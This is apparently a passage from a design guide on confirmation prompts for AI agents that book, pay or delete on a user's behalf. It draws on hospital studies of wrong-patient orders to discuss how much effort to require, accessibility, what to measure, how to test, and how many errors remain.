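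| Send this email to Ana Reis and Tom Berg, then move any other meetings that clash and let people know | No. The agent hasn't found the other meetings and doesn't know whom it would contact |

The second prompt has the same weakness as asking before the task begins, since she would be approving a description. The agent should look through the calendar first. If it finds three more meetings, it can list them all in one prompt with the proposed times.

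When a prompt groups several actions, the user should be able to accept one and refuse another. Otherwise, the prompt can work like Citigroup's pop-up of alerts. An action with much worse consequences than the others should have its own prompt, even if it is ready at the same time. If an action depends on an earlier one that fails, the application should stop and ask again.

### How much effort to require

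Developers can make approval as easy as a single click or deliberately harder.

| What the person does | What this adds | How it can fail | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a button | A chance to read | She selects it out of habit | Most purchases and messages |
| Types a name or value | She has to look at one detail | She copies it from the screen | Deleting a database, paying someone new |
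| Gets another person's approval | Someone who may know more | Each relies on the other | Large company payments, changes to live systems |
| Performs the step herself | The agent can't complete it alone | She presses the last button without checking the form | Changing a password |

#### Clicking and retyping

The best evidence on the first two comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order drugs or tests for the wrong patient because they have the wrong electronic record open. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of two ways to prevent these errors, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions.

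*Our Impact*, a page from the Columbia University research centre, describes the two prompts. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and clicked once to continue. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the screen. The third group saw neither prompt.

The researchers couldn't observe every mistake, so they searched the records for a sign of one: a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were wrong-patient orders.

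The single click reduced the odds of such an event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2–28%), and retyping reduced them by 41% (29–50%), so retyping almost certainly worked better. But even with retyping, about 60% of the mistakes remained.

The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians noticed soon afterwards, and the worst mistakes may be those that nobody noticed. The prompts also appeared before the clinicians wrote their orders. That timing is reasonable for confirming the patient, who doesn't change while the clinician chooses a drug, but it means the trial can only compare how much effort the prompts require and can't show when to ask for confirmation.

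It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the typing itself. Lombardi (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, describes a similar prompt at a Bronx hospital, where clinicians entered initials and a birth year. Staff reported that the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. Wrong-patient orders in the department fell by 35%, from about six a week to four, but this was measured over only eight weeks and without a control group.

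Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a prompt that required no typing. Clinicians at five emergency departments had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 24.8% below the original rate two years later. The departments weren't randomised, so this result can't be compared directly with the other two. It does suggest that a short enforced pause accounts for part of the effect, and that habituation doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

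These prompts take time. Lombardi reports that Adelman's retyping prompt took 6.6 seconds per use and the one in the Bronx took 6.2, falling to 4.0 for clinicians who were used to it. Green and colleagues' prompt took 4.2 seconds on average. They calculated that preventing one mistake took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, which works out at roughly 1,300 prompts. According to a summary by the medical publisher NEJM, mistakes fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, and the prompts added about 2.1 minutes to a shift.

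Whether 1.5 hours is too much depends on how serious the mistake is, since it is a lot for a duplicate blood test but very little for a fatal dose.

Retyping is also a weaker check when the user can see the answer, which a developer can partly avoid. In the Bronx, the patient's details were still visible behind the prompt, and Lombardi points out that a clinician could copy them without checking whether this was the right patient. An agent that asks its user to type "prod-db-2" to delete "prod-db-2" has the same problem. A better prompt asks for something the user should know but can't see, such as the purpose of the database or the name of the person she is paying. The application needs a reliable answer to compare with hers, and if her instruction already contains that answer, she doesn't need to type it.

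#### Showing more and asking for less

Better information on the screen can sometimes replace extra effort. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.56 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient mistakes when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The photographs took no extra time. The study was observational, but its result fits with other work, and US guidance now recommends photographs.

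An agent's prompt could similarly show a picture of the product, the recipient's profile photo or a small map of the hotel's location. Users may notice more quickly from a photo than from an email address that the agent has chosen the wrong Ana.

Too many obstacles can make people less safe. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the US guidance dropped its advice to limit clinicians to one open patient record at a time. Several studies, including a randomised trial, found that the limit didn't reduce mistakes. Clinicians got around it by borrowing colleagues' logins or giving orders aloud. Some hospital staff also scanned copies of patients' wristbands away from the bedside, which passed the barcode check without confirming who was in the bed. Users of AI agents can avoid confirmation prompts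 more easily, since many products let them turn on automatic approval.

#### Second approvers and hand-offs

A second person may catch something the first has missed, but not if both check the same thing. In *One Catastrophic Error Led to a Career Preventing Wrong Patient Ordering Errors*, Adelman (2023) recalls an elderly woman who received methadone intended for a 35-year-old man. A resident had selected the wrong patient, a pharmacist approved the order, and a nurse in training gave the drug to the woman, who ended up in intensive care. An order can look normal to a pharmacist who doesn't know that the doctor meant it for someone else.

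The second approver therefore needs the original instruction as well as the proposed action, and ideally shouldn't see the first person's answer. They also need time. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, an interview study of 26 nurses and designated checkers who double-check high-risk drugs, mentions a distraction-free area as something that would help. The interviews don't show how many errors a second check prevents.

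A hand-off is most useful when the final step needs a secret, because the user can type her new password without the agent having it. It helps less with the hotel booking, because if the agent has filled in the form and the traveller only presses "Book and pay", she can overlook the wrong month as easily as she could in a prompt. The application should show her the same details a confirmation prompt would before she takes over.

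### Screen readers and phones

A prompt can exclude people who don't use a mouse or can't see the screen. Cloudscape requires that users be able to reach all the content by keyboard, in a logical order. It also requires ARIA labels, which are descriptions in a web page that screen-reading software can read aloud. It recommends "select" instead of "click", and "previous" instead of "above", because a direction on the screen may not make sense to someone listening to the page.

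The order of the facts matters even more to someone listening to the prompt, because they can't glance at the price. When the prompt opens, the application should move the keyboard focus to the heading, not to the "Pay" button. Any warning shown in red also needs to be stated in words. Retyping can be slow or painful for some people, so the developer should offer another way to show the same knowledge, such as choosing the right recipient from four names. A prompt that expires should stay open long enough for someone to hear it twice.

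On a phone, a notification may show only the first line, which is another reason to put the amount and the refund terms in the heading. The notification shouldn't have an "Approve" button, because the user could then pay without opening the details. Sensitive information should stay off the lock screen, where other people may see it.

People also answer prompts while doing other things. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes a simulated chemotherapy clinic in which interrupted nurses missed errors in several of the details they had to verify. The traveller might get her prompt in a taxi, halfway through a call. A "Decide later" button, shown with the request's expiry time, lets her wait until she can read the prompt.

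### What to measure

A developer needs several measures besides the approval rate.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | Of the cases in which the agent should ask, the share in which it does | An agent that asks before every click scores 100% |
| Over-asking | The share of prompts that the user didn't need | An agent that never asks scores 0% |
| Prompts per task | The average number of prompts the user has to answer | One prompt may contain twenty decisions |
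| Decision time | The time from opening the prompt to answering it | A slow answer may mean confusion or a ringing phone |
| Catch rate | The share of planted errors that people refuse or correct | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |

The catch rate matters most because it is the only measure of whether people stop mistakes. The developer should report it alongside the share of correct actions that people refused. Decision times for correct and incorrect prompts are also worth comparing. Clinicians in Green and colleagues' study took only slightly longer when they went on to report the wrong patient (4.9 seconds) than when they did not (4.1 seconds).

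### How to test it

Developers can first test the software without recruiting anyone. OpenAI's booking demo has a rehearsal mode that runs on scripted choices, without calling a model. This mode tests only OpenAI's sample code, so developers have to add checks for their own systems. In a similar desktop exercise, the agent saves a short note. The program won't start if the note already exists, because a note left over from an earlier run would count as a success. A booking test should start with no bookings for the same reason.

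| What the tester arranges | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Everything is correct | One prompt and one booking |
| The page shows June, but the instruction specifies May | The application flags the difference |
| The agent reports €240, but the page shows €280 | The prompt shows €280 |
| The price rises after approval | No payment, and a new prompt |
| A banner moves the button after approval | The application finds the right button or stops |
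| The user declines | No booking on this site or any other |
| Nobody answers | No booking, and the request expires |

The tester should check the outcome in the booking site's records, as Zhou and colleagues did. It's also worth testing the prompt itself for failures. During the trial run in the Bronx, some orders went through without a prompt. After some clinicians identified a patient incorrectly, the system locked them out of ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. When the hospital switched the prompt on for the emergency department, it appeared in every department.

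Testing with people takes longer. Each participant could get a set of instructions and 40 prompts, two of which contain a planted error. Two is few enough that people don't expect a mistake every time. The errors should vary, for example a wrong date for one person and a wrong recipient for another, and some should come near the end. Some participants should use a phone, and some should be interrupted.

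SEAM pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones, and the same design could help interpret the refusals. If one group sees a prompt with the wrong recipient and another sees the same prompt with the right one, comparing their refusal rates shows whether people noticed the recipient or were just being cautious.

If 50 participants each see two planted errors, they will see 100 between them. If they catch 50, the true catch rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. That range is narrow enough to identify a bad prompt, but not to choose between two decent ones. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 planted errors for each version, and somewhat more if each participant sees several. The test must use fictional accounts, or block the action when someone approves it.

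### How many errors remain

Recall and the catch rate together give a rough estimate of how many errors get through. Operator's early figures, 5 severe or hard-to-reverse errors per 100 tasks and 92% confirmation recall, can serve as an example. An error gets stopped only if the agent asks and the person notices, so the expected number left per 100 tasks is:

$$5 \times (1 - 0.92 \times \text{catch rate})$$

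If people catch half of the errors they see, confirmation stops 2.3 of the 5 errors (46%) and 2.7 remain. The table also shows what would happen if the developer raised recall to 99%.

| Errors people catch | Errors left at 92% recall | Errors left at 99% recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| Half | 2.700 | 2.525 | 0.175 |
| A tenth | 4.540 | 4.505 | 0.035 |

If people catch every error they are asked about, raising recall removes seven-eighths of the remaining errors. If they catch half, it prevents one more error in about 570 tasks, and if they catch a tenth, one more in about 2,900. At a catch rate of 50%, improving the prompt so that people catch 54% would prevent as many errors as raising recall.

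Higher recall can leave more errors uncaught. Suppose the developer reaches 99% by having the agent ask whenever it is in doubt, and the extra prompts reduce the catch rate from 50% to 45%. About 2.8 errors then remain per 100 tasks, slightly more than before. An approval gate avoids this if it covers only payments and other listed actions, because it can raise recall on those without adding prompts elsewhere. But even with perfect recall, half of the errors would remain if people caught only half of those they were asked about.

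The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 5 errors and the 92% come from different sets of tasks, and the formula treats them as if they described the same work. Five errors in 100 tasks is also a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.
- All five errors have to occur at steps where the agent should ask. One was the misdated medication reminder, and a developer might not require confirmation for reminders.
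- The agent is just as likely to ask when it has made a mistake as when it hasn't. This is doubtful, since an agent that misunderstands a page may also fail to recognise the risk. If recall were only 70% at the steps that had gone wrong, 3.25 errors would remain at a catch rate of one half.
- A refusal prevents the harm, and the agent doesn't make another severe error when it tries again.

The error count is from January 2025, so a developer should replace both figures with results from the current agent, ideally measured on the same tasks. The share of errors that remains doesn't depend on the initial number of errors.

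The same figures give a rough estimate of the time confirmations take. If each of the 100 tasks needs one confirmation, the agent asks 92 times. At 20 seconds per answer, the user spends about 31 minutes. With a catch rate of one half, this prevents 2.3 severe errors, or one for every 13 minutes of reading. If a better agent made only one severe error in 1,000 tasks and nothing else changed, preventing one would take about 11 hours. That is too long to spend preventing a wrong grocery item, but reasonable for protecting the only copy of a company's records.
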